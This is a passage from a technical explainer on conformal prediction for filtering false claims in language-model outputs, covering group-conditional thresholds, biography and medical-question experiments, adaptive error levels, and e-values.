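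Jung and colleagues first tested the algorithms on simulated data with 20 overlapping groups, 15,000 calibration examples and a coverage target of 90%. The regression's coverage was almost exactly 90% in every group, and the patching algorithm's was off by at most about one percentage point. The strictest-threshold method had coverage well above 90% in nearly all groups. The second test was to predict incomes from US census data, with overlapping groups based on race and sex. In California, both algorithms were again close to the target in every group, while the strictest-threshold method generally gave much wider ranges.

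These were large samples, but the patching algorithm's worst-case theorem requires far more than 90,000 calibration examples, although the algorithm needed only about 46 patches on average in the simulation and 11 on the California data. Regression, by contrast, can overfit the calibration scores. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) simulated this with 300 examples and a permitted failure rate of 10%. The failure rate was on target with one feature but more than twice the permitted rate with 90, even though the regression used the correct type of model.

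### Coverage as a condition on weightings

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, removed this bias by including the new prompt in the regression. They began by rewriting per-prompt coverage. Let C be 1 if the output for a new prompt X is correct and 0 if it isn't. Per-prompt coverage is exactly 1 − α everywhere if and only if

E[f(X) × (C − (1 − α))] = 0 for every weighting f,

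where E is the average over new prompts and calibration sets, and a weighting is any function that assigns a number to each prompt.

To check the equivalence, let gap(x) be the difference between coverage at prompt x and the target. If the gap is zero at every prompt, its weighted average is zero for any weighting f. Conversely, if the condition holds for every f, it holds when f is the gap. The average of gap(X)² is then zero, so the gap is zero at almost every prompt.

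No method can usefully meet this condition for all weightings, since that would be per-prompt coverage without further assumptions. Gibbs and colleagues therefore required it only for a chosen function class. The developer picks a feature map, a list of d properties Φ_1(x), …, Φ_d(x) of the prompt, and the class contains every weighted sum of them:

f(x) = β_1Φ_1(x) + … + β_dΦ_d(x).

The condition then reduces to d equations, one for each property.

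The thresholds come from the same class, so they too are weighted sums of the properties. For each new prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Guess a conformity score s for the new prompt, and add the pair to the n calibration examples.
2. Find the function g_s in the class that has the lowest total pinball loss on all n + 1 examples.
3. Accept the guess if s is no higher than g_s(X), the fitted threshold at the new prompt.
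4. Use the highest accepted guess as the prompt's threshold.

For a version with a precise rule for scores exactly on the fitted threshold, the team proved that the verdict changes from accept to reject only once as the score s rises. A computer can therefore find the cut-off with a binary search, or with faster methods from linear programming, instead of trying every possible score, which would take too long.

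The coverage proof uses the case where the guess equals the true hidden score. The output is correct exactly when the method accepts this guess.

1. At the minimum of the loss, moving the thresholds slightly in the direction of any f in the class cannot help. If no score lies exactly on its fitted threshold, the slope of the loss in that direction must be zero. This means that the sum of f(X_i)(C_i − (1 − α)) over all n + 1 examples is zero, where C_i is 1 if score i is at or below its fitted threshold and 0 otherwise.
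2. The regression treats the n + 1 examples identically, and the examples are exchangeable, so every term in the sum has the same expected value.
3. Since the terms add up to zero, each has an expected value of zero, including the one for the new prompt. This is the required condition.

Ordinary regression satisfies the same equation only for the n calibration examples. The fit doesn't include the new prompt, so the second step fails.

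In reality, a fitted function with d coefficients usually passes exactly through some of the scores. Counting these as correct pushes coverage slightly above the target, so the theorem gives coverage of at least 1 − α for non-negative weightings. If the scores are continuous, coverage for a group G is also at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / [(n + 1) × P(prompt in G)].

With 1,000 calibration examples, five groups and α = 0.1, a group that contains 20% of prompts has coverage between 90% and about 92.5%. This coverage is an average over calibration sets, as in split conformal prediction. Jung and colleagues' regression has a stronger type of guarantee, which holds with high probability for the particular thresholds in use, but its error margin shrinks much more slowly as the sample grows.

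### Exact coverage through randomization

A random rule for scores on the fitted threshold gives exact equality. The optimization assigns each example a number η, which is −α if the score is below its fitted threshold, 1 − α if it is above, and a value between these if it is on the threshold. For every f in the class, the sum of f(X_i)η_i over the n + 1 examples is zero, whether or not any scores lie on the threshold.

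The randomized method draws a number U uniformly between −α and 1 − α, and accepts a guess if the new prompt's η is below U. The range has length 1, so the probability of acceptance given η is 1 − α − η. When the guess is the true score, the average of f(X)(C − (1 − α)) therefore equals minus the average of f(X)η, which is zero by the same symmetry argument.

This exactness has a practical drawback. In their 2025 paper, Gibbs and colleagues simulated 200 examples with 40 features and found that the average cut-off could change by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on U. A user who asked the same question twice could get a heavily filtered answer once and a lightly filtered one the next time, even if the model's response was identical. The variation shrinks when there are few features relative to the number of examples. The paper offers three alternatives without randomization, two of which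 need as little computation for each new case as ordinary regression. The alternatives performed well in simulations, but the proofs show only that coverage approaches the target in large samples from an idealized model.

### What different features guarantee

The feature map determines the guarantee, and simple feature maps give the earlier methods' guarantees. An indicator is a property that equals 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else.

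| Properties in the feature map | Form of the threshold | Prompts over which average coverage is at least 1 − α |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | The same for all prompts | The whole mix |
| Indicators of separate groups | One for each group | Each group |
| Indicators of overlapping groups | Sum of the adjustments for a prompt's groups | Each group |
| A constant and an obscurity score z from 0 to 1 | A straight line in z | The whole mix, and mixes weighted by z or by 1 − z |

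If the regression uses only a constant, the method gives the split conformal threshold, and the guessed score accounts for the "+1" in ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. If it uses indicators of non-overlapping groups, the regression splits into one calculation per group and gives the Mondrian thresholds.

Every non-negative f in the class also describes a covariate shift, in which prompts with f(x) = 2 become twice as common relative to prompts with f(x) = 1, and so on. The function f is then the density ratio, up to a constant factor, and coverage in the new mix is still at least 1 − α. Tibshirani and colleagues' method requires knowing the shift in advance, whereas this guarantee holds for all the shifts in the class at once. In the example with common and rare topics, a feature map with both indicators gives a class that contains the function equal to 0.625 on common topics and 2.5 on rare ones. The class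 also contains the function for every other mix of the two, so the developer doesn't need to know which mix will occur.

Using a smooth property such as obscurity takes less data than using many narrow groups, but it is easy to mistake the guarantee for one that holds at every level of obscurity. Suppose a third of prompts have z = 0, a third have z = 0.5 and a third have z = 1, with coverage of 95%, 80% and 95%. Average coverage is 90%. Coverage weighted by z is also 90%, since (0.5 × 80% + 1 × 95%)/1.5 = 90%, and so is coverage weighted by 1 − z. Coverage therefore meets all the conditions in the table's last row, even though prompts of medium obscurity fail twice as often as permitted. A developer who wants a guarantee for those prompts has to add an indicator for them.

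Smooth features may still improve coverage for groups that the guarantee leaves out. Gibbs and colleagues predicted crime rates in US communities, using the population shares of four racial groups as features and 650 calibration examples. Coverage was on target when communities were weighted by each group's share, while a single threshold was on target only overall. Coverage also improved in communities where a group's share was in the top 10%, although the features included no indicators for these communities.

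The features can also be predictions. In another test, on microscope images of cells from different experiments, the team trained a classifier to estimate which experiment each image came from and used the estimated probabilities as features. Coverage was good for every experiment and cell type, and no one had to label new images by experiment.

A longer feature map can make prediction sets larger. In simulations where no feature was related to the outcome, Gibbs and colleagues found that the sets grew as the number of features increased. With at least n + 1 unrestricted features, the regression can fit every score exactly, so it accepts any guess and the prediction set is useless. They also studied infinite function classes, such as all smooth weightings, with a penalty on complicated thresholds. Exact coverage is not possible for these classes, but the fitted thresholds can be used to estimate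 the shortfall for each weighting. In the crime data, these estimates correctly indicated that coverage was too low in older communities.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that developers typically don't know the right function class, and reports that the stronger guarantee leads to larger prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage* (2025) proposes choosing a few features that predict where an ordinary threshold will give too much or too little coverage. Cherian and colleagues adapted the 2023 method to filter language models' claims.

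### A question that belongs to two groups

Guarantees for overlapping groups don't extend to their overlap. Suppose 100 prompts are about medicine and 100 are about children, with 20 prompts in both groups. If ten outputs fail, all in the overlap, the failure rate is 10% in each group but 50% in the overlap.

| Prompts | Number | Failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all | 100 | 10 | 90% |
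| Children, all | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Medicine only | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Children only | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Both | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Both groups have exactly 90% coverage, so both guarantees hold. But half of the outputs fail for questions about a child's medicine, which belong to both groups.

The parent can still infer something. The failures in the overlap can't outnumber the failures in either group, so

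failure rate in the overlap ≤ α × (size of the smaller group) / (size of the overlap).

Here the limit is 0.1 × 100/20 = 50%, so the example is the worst case that the two guarantees allow. Coverage in the overlap would be at least 87.5% if the groups shared 80 prompts, but could be zero if they shared ten or fewer. The 90% figure for medicine applies to a question picked at random from all medical questions, so it is no longer the relevant figure once the parent considers that the question is also about a child.

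Regression can produce thresholds like these even when it works perfectly. Suppose all 160 prompts that belong to only one group have a conformity score of 0.2, while ten of the 20 shared prompts score 0.1 and the other ten score 0.9. With an adjustment of 0.3 for each group, the threshold is 0.3 outside the overlap and 0.6 inside it. Each group then has 90 correct outputs and ten failures, so the penalties balance and these adjustments minimize the pinball loss.

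The patching algorithm would detect this problem, because only prompts in the overlap have a threshold of 0.6, and their coverage is 50%. But if every prompt had a threshold of 0.5 and the same ten outputs failed, coverage at that threshold would be 90% in both groups, so the algorithm would find nothing to correct.

The developer can solve the problem by adding an indicator for the overlap, meaning questions about both medicine and children. The function class then also contains the medicine indicator minus the overlap indicator, which picks out questions about medicine but not children. Each of the three parts (medicine only, children only and both) now has its own guarantee, just as it would under Mondrian calibration with three separate groups, and has to meet the same minimum size.

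The number of separate parts grows quickly as properties are added. Jung and colleagues' 20 simulated groups came from ten yes-or-no properties, which have 1,024 possible combinations. Their 15,000 calibration examples included about 7,500 for each group but only about 15 for each combination.

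## Biography tests of the average guarantee, 2024

By 2023 statisticians had developed the theory of feature-based thresholds and tried it on crime rates, incomes and microscope images, but not on text. In mid-2024, two teams measured how much coverage varies between groups of prompts when a language model writes a long answer. Both teams asked for biographies. Only the name changes between prompts, so differences in coverage come from the person, and software can check the claims against Wikipedia.

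The models that wrote the biographies are now old. Cherian and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) used two small models with downloadable weights, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. The gaps are probably a different size in current models, but they have the same cause in any model, which is that a single threshold has low coverage wherever false claims tend to get high claim scores.

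### Feature-based thresholds for a claim filter

In 2023, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès published a method that makes the threshold a weighted sum of a prompt's properties. It guarantees coverage under every non-negative weighting of prompts that is built from the same properties. To use it on filtered text, Cherian and colleagues needed a conformity score that works for many definitions of a good answer.

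The loss measures how bad a filtered answer is, based on whether each of its claims is labeled true or false. The designer sets an allowance, and a filtered answer counts as correct if its loss is no higher than this. In the biography test, the loss was the number of false claims left in the text and the allowance was three. The conformity score of a calibration answer is the lowest threshold that brings the loss within the allowance.

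Suppose up to three false claims are allowed, and a biography contains five, scoring 0.88, 0.74, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.30. Removing every claim that scores 0.47 or less leaves three false claims, so the biography's conformity score is 0.47. A biography with three or fewer false claims needs no filtering and gets the lowest possible conformity score. If no false claims were allowed, the first biography's conformity score would be 0.88.

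One of the two conditions that their Theorem 3.1 places on the loss is that it be monotone, meaning that deleting more claims never increases it. The output is then correct exactly when the threshold is at or above the hidden conformity score, as the coverage proof requires. The number of false claims meets this condition, but the share of false claims can rise as claims are deleted. If an answer has one false claim scoring 0.9 and three true claims scoring 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the false share is 25% before filtering, 50% at a threshold of 0.7 and 100% at a threshold of 0.85. A designer who wants to limit the share has to use the lowest threshold at which the share is within the limit and stays within it at every higher threshold.

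The other condition is that an empty answer has zero loss, so the filter can always abstain. Without this condition, some calibration answers might fail at every threshold and so have no finite conformity score.

Under these conditions, and if the calibration and new examples are exchangeable, the guarantee from 2023 carries over. Since each example includes the model's response, the threshold can depend on properties of the response as well as the prompt, such as its length. It can't depend on the labels, which don't exist for a new answer. (The same paper also introduced error levels that vary by prompt and a way to improve the claim scores.)

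### Coverage and page views

Cherian and colleagues took 8,516 names from Wikipedia and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write a biography of each person. A language model then labelled the claims, because paying people to check so many would have been very expensive. In each of 200 trials, the team calibrated on 5,890 biographies and tested on 2,500.

In the 2024 tests, the biographies were sorted into five groups by how well known each person was, measured by views of the person's Wikipedia page. Page views stand in for the amount of text about a person in the model's training data, which outsiders can't observe. They can be a poor estimate, because someone who became famous after the model's training ended has many page views but little training text, while a medieval bishop may have a large literature and few page views. They are still useful because a developer can look them up before the model answers,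 so a threshold can depend on them. But many things that people ask chatbots about, such as a local firm or an unusual combination of drugs, have no page of their own.

With a single threshold, overall coverage matched the target, but coverage fell from above the target for people with the most page views to below it for those with the fewest. With a threshold that depended on page views, coverage was close to the target across the groups, but the filter had to delete more from the biographies of obscure people than from those of popular people.

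This test is lenient because it allows three false claims, and it is more lenient for obscure people because the filter leaves their biographies shorter. A filtered biography with three false claims counts as correct whether it has 20 claims (85% accurate) or six (50% accurate). Equal coverage in this sense therefore doesn't mean that a reader can trust each sentence equally.

### A cubic threshold and the least-viewed group

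The threshold in this test was a cubic polynomial in page views, and the feature map didn't include an indicator for any of the five groups. The theorem therefore guarantees coverage under cubic weightings of page views, but it doesn't imply the good coverage observed within the five groups.

The difference matters most at the obscure end, where the least-viewed group made up only 1.5% of the data. Suppose, for illustration, that the property is a person's popularity rank z, spread evenly from 0 for the least viewed to 1 for the most viewed. The cubic weighting (1 − z)(1 − 2z)² gives the least viewed person six times the average weight. No non-negative cubic can give anyone more than that, so the bottom 1.5% of people never receive more than 6 × 1.5% = 9% of the total weight. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, every biography in that group could fail without breaking the guarantee, as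 long as all the others were correct.

The cubic's advantage is a steadier threshold, provided that the right threshold changes smoothly with page views. The regression estimates just four coefficients from all 5,890 calibration biographies, of which about 88 belong to the least-viewed group. Mondrian calibration at α = 0.1 would set that group's threshold from those 88 alone, so the group's true coverage would follow a Beta(81, 8) distribution, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

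The 200 trials are also weaker evidence about this group than they appear, because the whole collection contains only about 128 of these people, with around 38 in each test set. Repeating the split averages out chance differences between splits, but it doesn't add people. If the true failure rate is 10%, the rate among 128 people has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, however many trials the team runs.

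### Seventy-seven overlapping groups

Page views rank people by a single measure, but Liu and Wu wanted to know what happens when each person belongs to many groups at once. They found 8,541 people in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries, by matching names in the answers and accompanying articles to entries in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They then prompted Llama and Mistral for a bio of each person. Llama's replies contained about 24 claims each, and Mistral's about 35.

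Wikidata supplied five attributes:

- the number of properties recorded for the person, in four bands (below 25, 25–49, 50–99, and 100 or more);
- nationality, in four world regions;
- sex or gender;
- whether the person plays a professional sport;
- whether the person has an entry in IMDb, the film and television database.

The number of properties is a rough measure of how much information about the person is available online, as page views were for Cherian and colleagues. Liu and Wu grouped people by single attributes and by pairs of attributes, such as women with few recorded properties, which gave 77 groups. They left out groups with less than 5% of the test set.

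Every test was run with three kinds of claim score. Self-consistency was a form of frequency scoring that used four extra biographies per person. For P(True), the model answered whether the claim was true, and the score compared the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false". For verbalized confidence, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the score was the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gave each number.

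Two filters ignored the groups. One was ordinary split conformal prediction, and the other was a quantile regression that predicts each biography's threshold from its claim scores. Because biographies differ in length, Liu and Wu stretched or squeezed each list of scores to 25 numbers before fitting the regression. Each filter also had a version that took account of the groups.

The group version of split conformal prediction works by patching. It starts with the single threshold and repeats these steps:

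1. Find the group with the largest squared coverage error, multiplied by the group's size.
2. Compute a threshold from that group's calibration biographies alone.
3. Give this threshold to every member of the group, replacing whatever they had.
4. Stop when the largest remaining error no longer shrinks, or after 100 rounds.

This algorithm is cruder than the patching algorithm of Jung and colleagues, which also checks coverage separately at each threshold value. With this algorithm, fixing one group can also undo part of the repair to another. For example, a French actress might first receive the threshold for women and then lose it when the algorithm corrects the threshold for Europeans.

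The group version of the regression adds indicators for group membership. To save computation, Liu and Wu included indicators only for single attributes, although they also tested the regression on pairs of attributes. Guarantees for two groups don't extend to their overlap, so even a perfect fit would not have given a guarantee for women with few recorded properties. The regression also penalized large coefficients and was fitted without the new prompt, so it lacked the exact guarantee of the 2023 method.

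### Accurate on average, uneven by group

Liu and Wu split the people at random into 80% for calibration and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over ten splits. They tried target coverages from 50% to 90%. All four filters hit the overall target almost exactly, but the two that ignored group membership were less accurate within groups. Their coverage error, the absolute gap between a group's coverage and the target, reached an average of about ten percentage points across all groups in some settings.

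The group versions lowered the average group error at every target, for both models and all three claim scores. For the 90% target with self-consistency scores, Liu and Wu listed the five groups whose error fell most and the five whose error rose most. The table shows the mean error for each set of five, in percentage points, without and with group information.

| Filter and model | Five most improved groups | Five most worsened groups |
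|---|---|---|
| Patching, Llama | 3.3 → 1.8 | 2.3 → 2.9 |
| Patching, Mistral | 3.6 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 2.3 |
| Regression, Llama | 5.8 → 1.9 | 1.8 → 2.7 |
| Regression, Mistral | 7.3 → 1.7 | 2.0 → 3.0 |

The gains are larger than the losses, especially for regression. But even before correction, the errors in these lists are below eight points, so the averages of around ten points probably come from lower targets or other claim scores. Liu and Wu consider targets below about 80% too weak to be of much use.

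Regression without group information did worse on groups than a single threshold, although it could adjust to each biography's claim scores. It was least accurate for people with fewer than 25 recorded properties. For that group as a whole, adding group indicators cut the error from 5.6 to 1.7 points with Llama and from 6.6 to 1.2 with Mistral. One explanation is that self-consistency scores are misleading more often when the model has little information about someone. If it invents the same plausible university in all five biographies, the invention gets a perfect score. Regression on the scores alone can't separate such inventions from facts, but with an indicator for obscure people it can apply a stricter threshold to their biographies.

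Each group version kept about as many claims per biography as its counterpart and returned about as many empty answers. Some examples from the paper show larger changes for individuals. For the actor Henry Cavill, the single threshold kept one of Llama's claims, that he was born in Jersey, while patching kept four and the group regression kept nine. Liu and Wu picked these examples from cases in which every output was correct, so the examples don't measure how often such changes occur.

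### Smaller gains than for single claims

In a second experiment in the same paper, Liu and Wu studied the calibration of claim scores. A claim score is calibrated if, for example, about 75% of all claims with a score of 0.75 are true. This kind of calibration concerns single claims, whereas a conformal guarantee concerns whole biographies. As in the first experiment, they compared standard corrections with versions that account for groups, and the improvements were sometimes tenfold or more.

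Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a logistic curve to the scores, reduced the overall calibration error of Llama's self-consistency scores to 0.00022. In the worst group, people from Europe or the Middle East with few recorded properties, the error was 0.058, about 263 times as large. Adding group indicators to the fit reduced this group's error to 0.006.

These figures are averages of squared gaps, while the coverage errors are plain gaps, and squaring makes any improvement look bigger. After taking square roots, we see that the correction cut the worst group's error from about 24 percentage points to about 8, a threefold improvement instead of a ninefold one. The best conformal results are comparable. In Mistral's biographies of North Americans with few recorded properties, group indicators cut the regression's coverage error from 8.0 to 1.4 points.

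Sample size explains much of the remaining difference. Liu and Wu suggest it as one reason, and say the conformal problem may also be harder. Each biography has dozens of labelled claims but only one conformity score. For Llama, the calibration half of the claim experiment had about 165,000 examples, while that of the conformal experiment had 6,833. Claims in the same biography aren't independent, so the claim experiment's real advantage is less than 24 to 1, but it is still large.

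A small test set also limits how low the measured error can go. The smallest groups allowed had about 85 test biographies per split. If such a group's true coverage were exactly 90%, chance alone would still make its measured coverage miss the target by 2.6 points on average. For a group with a fifth of the test set, the average miss would be 1.3 points. If Liu and Wu took the absolute error in each split before averaging over splits, the corrected errors in the table, between 1.7 and 3.0 points, are close to what a perfect method would have scored, and no method could have shown a much larger gain. The same noise accounts for some of the improved and worsened groups, because the largest changes among 77 noisy ones will include some in both directions.

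Their test on a smaller collection, the 683 people from the FActScore benchmark, fits this explanation. Group information still roughly halved the average calibration error for single claims (from 0.017 to 0.009 with Llama, using the logistic correction), but it did not visibly improve conformal coverage. The conformal filters had 546 biographies for calibration and 137 for testing, so a group with 5% of the test set contained about seven people. Measured coverage among seven people can only be a multiple of one-seventh, and the nearest values to 90% are 86% and 100%.

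### Errors in both directions

An absolute error doesn't distinguish too little coverage from too much. With a 90% target, the average error is five points if one group has 85% coverage and another has 95%. It is also five points if both have 95%, but then readers lose some true claims and nobody gets more errors than promised. Liu and Wu's averages therefore don't show how far below the target a group fell. Since overall coverage was on target, some groups must have been above it and others below, and people with few recorded properties are the most likely to be below. Worst-group coverage, the lowest figure among the groups, would show the shortfall directly, but their group results for conformal prediction give averages over all groups and the largest changes.

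Because the groups overlap, an average over all 77 contains far fewer than 77 separate tests. A person with all five attributes belongs to as many as 15 groups, five defined by one attribute and ten by a pair. If a filter performs badly on obscure people, the same failures appear in the group for low property counts and again in that group's combinations with nationality, gender and the other attributes.

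### Machine-made labels

Both studies depend on automatic labels. In Liu and Wu's study, Llama 2 7B Chat split the biographies into claims and, with help from a second language model, judged whether Wikipedia passages supported each one. The same small model had also written half of the biographies. The claim that Anaximander's work "has survived to the present day" was labeled correct, although historians know the Greek philosopher's writing only from a single quoted fragment and later summaries.

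Random mistakes of this kind would make the comparison between groups less precise, but mistakes that depend on popularity could create a gap or hide one. An obscure person usually has a short Wikipedia article, so a true claim that the article omits may count as false, which makes coverage for obscure people look worse than it is. A labeller that accepts plausible falsehoods about obscure people would have the opposite effect. Neither team measured how label errors vary with popularity, so the size of the gap between famous and obscure people remains uncertain. Checking a few hundred claims by hand in each group would have reduced this uncertainty. Group-specific thresholds can't correct such errors, because they are calibrated on the same labels.

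### Beyond one prompt about famous people

Everyone in both studies had an entry in Wikipedia or Wikidata, and the people in Liu and Wu's study came from material linked to real search queries. Even the least-viewed person in either study is better documented than most people, companies or places a user might ask about. The gap could be wider for these less documented subjects, but neither experiment can measure it.

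Using a single prompt template also limits the test to one kind of difficulty, how much the model knows about the subject. Mathematics problems can be hard in a different way, because a model can fail to solve one even if it has read all the relevant textbooks. Ye and colleagues later tested school mathematics problems, trivia questions and image captions, and found that a single cut-off tended to have low coverage on the hardest inputs there too. For long answers about inventions and landmarks, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single threshold met the target on average, but only a threshold that adapted to the prompt came close to it in both categories. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) again groups biographies by page views, but uses a separate threshold for each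 group.

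## Error levels that change with the prompt, 2024–2025

In the biography tests, a threshold that depended on page views brought coverage close to the target for obscure people, but the filter had to delete more from their biographies. Any filter with a fixed error level has this drawback where the claim scores are poor. In the same 2024 paper, Cherian and colleagues proposed instead keeping most of every answer and attaching a probability that what remains is correct.

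In the paper's example, GPT-3.5-Turbo recommends the shingles vaccine for adults aged 50 and older, in two doses two to six months apart, once in a lifetime. The 90% filter deleted nearly all of this answer, while a filter with a level of 63% kept nearly all of it. The second filter also used better claim scores, so the lower level explains only part of the difference. At 63%, about 37 in every 100 such answers still contain at least one false claim, and nothing marks which claim is false.

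### Fitting a level to each prompt

Level-adaptive conformal prediction replaces the single error level α with a function α(x), where x stands for properties of the prompt and the response. The announced level, 1 − α(x), appears with the answer. In the team's test on medical questions, the aim was to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer, and the procedure was as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled answers for choosing levels, and divide them into two halves.
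2. On the first half, fit feature-based thresholds at each of 50 error levels between 0 and 1.
3. Apply all 50 filters to each answer in the second half. Record the smallest error level at which the answer keeps at least 70% of its claims, both there and at every higher error level.
4. Fit a regression that predicts this number from the features. The result is α(x).
5. On separate calibration data, fit the final thresholds with α(x) in place of α.

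Suppose an answer has ten claims, and the filters keep two of them at an error level of 0.1, five at 0.2, seven at 0.3 and at least eight at every higher level. Step 3 records 0.3, which corresponds to an announced level of 70%. The 50 filters come from separate regressions, so a higher error level can occasionally produce a stricter threshold. Step 3 therefore checks the higher error levels too.

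The regression in step 4 estimates the 85th percentile of the recorded numbers, not their average, so that α(x) is high enough for about 85% of answers. The team then limited α(x) to between 0.1 and 0.5. This kept every announced level between 50% and 90%, but meant that the hardest answers could still lose more than 30% of their claims. The theorem guarantees the announced level but not the 70% retention, which is only a design goal.

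Step 5 uses the pinball loss, but each calibration answer now has its own penalties. The loss still penalizes a threshold that is too permissive nine times as heavily as one that is too strict where α(x) = 0.1, but only 1.5 times as heavily where α(x) = 0.4.

The coverage proof for randomized thresholds needs one change. The optimization's number η for each example, and the random number U for the new prompt, now have ranges that depend on that example's own error level. Each range still has length 1, so the rest of the proof is the same. The result is Theorem 3.2 of the paper:

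E[f(X) × (C − (1 − α(X)))] = 0 for every weighting f in the function class,

where C is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't.

### When the announced level is meaningless

If the function class contains only constants, the theorem reduces to

P(output correct) = average of 1 − α(X).

The overall share of correct outputs then matches the average announced level, but the level attached to any one answer may give the user no information about that answer.

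Cherian and colleagues showed in a simulation that true coverage can be unrelated to the announced level. They drew the feature X and the conformity score independently from a standard normal distribution and set α(X) = 1/(1 + e^(−X)), so the announced level, 1 − α(X), fell from near 100% to near 0% as X rose. Because the score is independent of X, a single threshold gives the same coverage at every X. That coverage is about 50%, the average announced level, even though the announced level is 73% at X = −1 and 27% at X = 1. The result held in 500 trials with 1,000 calibration examples each.

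The remedy is to include α(x) in the feature map. This lets the threshold become stricter as the announced level rises, and in the simulation coverage followed the announced level closely. But this adds only one equation, so outputs in the middle of the range could still fail too often, as with a threshold based on an obscurity score.

A stronger remedy is to add an indicator to the feature map for each narrow band of announced levels. Among answers announced at 70–75%, the share that is correct then equals their average announced level. Multiplying these indicators by topic indicators gives the same guarantee within each topic, for example for medication questions announced at 70–75%. But eight bands and ten topics require 80 entries in the feature map, and Cherian and colleagues warn that such a large class can slow the computation and reduce retention.

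### Learning a better claim score

Instead of lowering the announced level, one can score claims more accurately, so that fewer true claims score below the false ones. Conditional boosting learns a weighted combination of existing claim scores, with weights chosen to keep as many claims as possible in held-out answers when the conditional method sets the thresholds.

The search uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps and needs to know how each change affects the number of claims kept. This is difficult for two reasons:

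- A claim is either kept or deleted, so the count changes in jumps. The method replaces each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve.
- Changing the weights also changes the conformity scores, and therefore the threshold. A regression with d coefficients normally passes exactly through d of the scores, and those d scores determine every threshold. A small enough change in the weights doesn't affect which answers they belong to, so the effect on the threshold follows from those answers alone.

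In the simplest case, the feature map contains only a constant, and the threshold equals the score of one false claim in one calibration answer. Suppose this claim has a frequency score of 0.8, and the model's own estimate of its probability is 0.4. For a true claim in a new answer, the two scores are 0.7 and 0.9. With frequency alone, the threshold is 0.8, so the filter deletes the true claim. With equal weights, the false claim scores 0.6 and the true one 0.8, so the filter keeps the true claim. Shifting more weight to the model's estimate keeps helping until another false claim sets the threshold.

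An earlier method, ConfTr by Stutz and co-workers, optimized scores in a similar way but required only marginal coverage, which is averaged over all inputs. Cherian and colleagues compared ConfTr with conditional boosting on simulated data whose spread grew steeply with one feature. ConfTr sometimes produced shorter intervals, but its coverage was extremely poor where the spread was largest, while conditional boosting had nearly perfect coverage throughout. With a chatbot, marginal boosting could likewise keep more claims overall by allowing more errors in answers to the hardest questions.

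### The test on medical questions

The questions came from MedLFQA, a benchmark that combines HealthSearchQA (3,047 questions), K-QA (1,077), MedicationQA (627) and LiveQA (100). About 4,300 questions remained after the team removed some unrelated to health. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered them, and GPT-4o split the answers into claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo then checked whether the benchmark's reference answer supported each claim.

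An output counted as correct if the reference answer supported every remaining claim, so a true claim that the reference omitted counted as an error. GPT-3.5-Turbo also graded its own answers and might have accepted its own errors. Physicians wrote the reference answers for 201 K-QA questions, and language models wrote the rest of the K-QA references.

The team used 1,421 questions to learn the claim score and the level function. They randomly split the rest into 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. The features were a constant, the lengths of the prompt and the response, the mean and standard deviation of the frequency scores, and an indicator for each source collection. For the final calibration, they added indicators for five-point bands of the announced level.

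| Claim score | Announced level | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency score | 90%, fixed | 24% on average |
| Boosted combination of four scores | 90%, fixed | 39% on average |
| Boosted combination of four scores | roughly 50–85%, varying by prompt | at least 70% in most answers |

Some of the rise from 24% to 39% may come from using four scores instead of one. Learning the weights still improved retention substantially in a separate comparison that started with an equally weighted mix of scores. When the level was adaptive, boosting raised the announced levels and left retention about the same.

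Within each five-point band, the share of correct outputs was close to the announced level. This is a weaker test than it seems, because the team had put the same bands in the feature map, so the theorem already guaranteed a match. The feature map had separate indicators for bands and collections but none for their combinations, so LiveQA questions announced at 80%, for example, had no guarantee of their own. The experiment could not have checked them either, since a test set contained only about a dozen LiveQA questions in total.

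The range stops at 50% at the bottom because the team set that limit on α(x). A level of 50% may not have been enough to keep 70% of every answer.

Adaptive levels can't make up for weak claim scores. In the biography data, where scores were less closely related to whether claims were true, a guarantee of no false claims would rarely have come with an announced level above 50%. The team therefore allowed up to three false claims per biography.

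### Choosing the level after seeing the output

The level function must be fixed before calibration. Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, say it must be independent of the scores, but Theorem 3.2 is less restrictive. In the medical test, α(x) depended on the mean and spread of an answer's claim scores. The theorem does rule out a level that depends on the calibration data, such as one that a user picks after comparing the filtered outputs at several levels.

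It is very tempting to choose α after seeing the filter's output. In an example from Dhillon and colleagues, a model solves a word problem in five steps, and a filter with α = 0.1 keeps the first two. The user then notices that α = 0.01 would have kept the same two steps and wants to claim 99% confidence in them.

Suppose every answer a model gives is false, and a user always keeps the answer and reports the smallest error level at which the filter would have kept it. With n calibration examples and no ties, this level is equally likely to be 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), and so on up to 1. About one answer in ten therefore has a reported error level of 10% or less, even though all of these answers are false. Statisticians call choosing the level this way p-hacking.

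One solution replaces ranks with e-values. An e-variable is a random quantity that is never negative and has an average of at most 1, and its observed value is an e-value. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, used e-variables to let the error level depend on the data, building on work by Nick Koning. The following derivation is for sets of answers, with positive conformity scores S_1, …, S_n for the calibration examples and a hidden score S_{n+1} for the correct answer to the new prompt:

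1. Let E be S_{n+1} divided by the average of all n + 1 scores.
2. Dividing each of the n + 1 scores by this average gives n + 1 ratios that add up to n + 1. By exchangeability they all have the same expected value, which must be 1. E is one of these ratios, so it is an e-variable.
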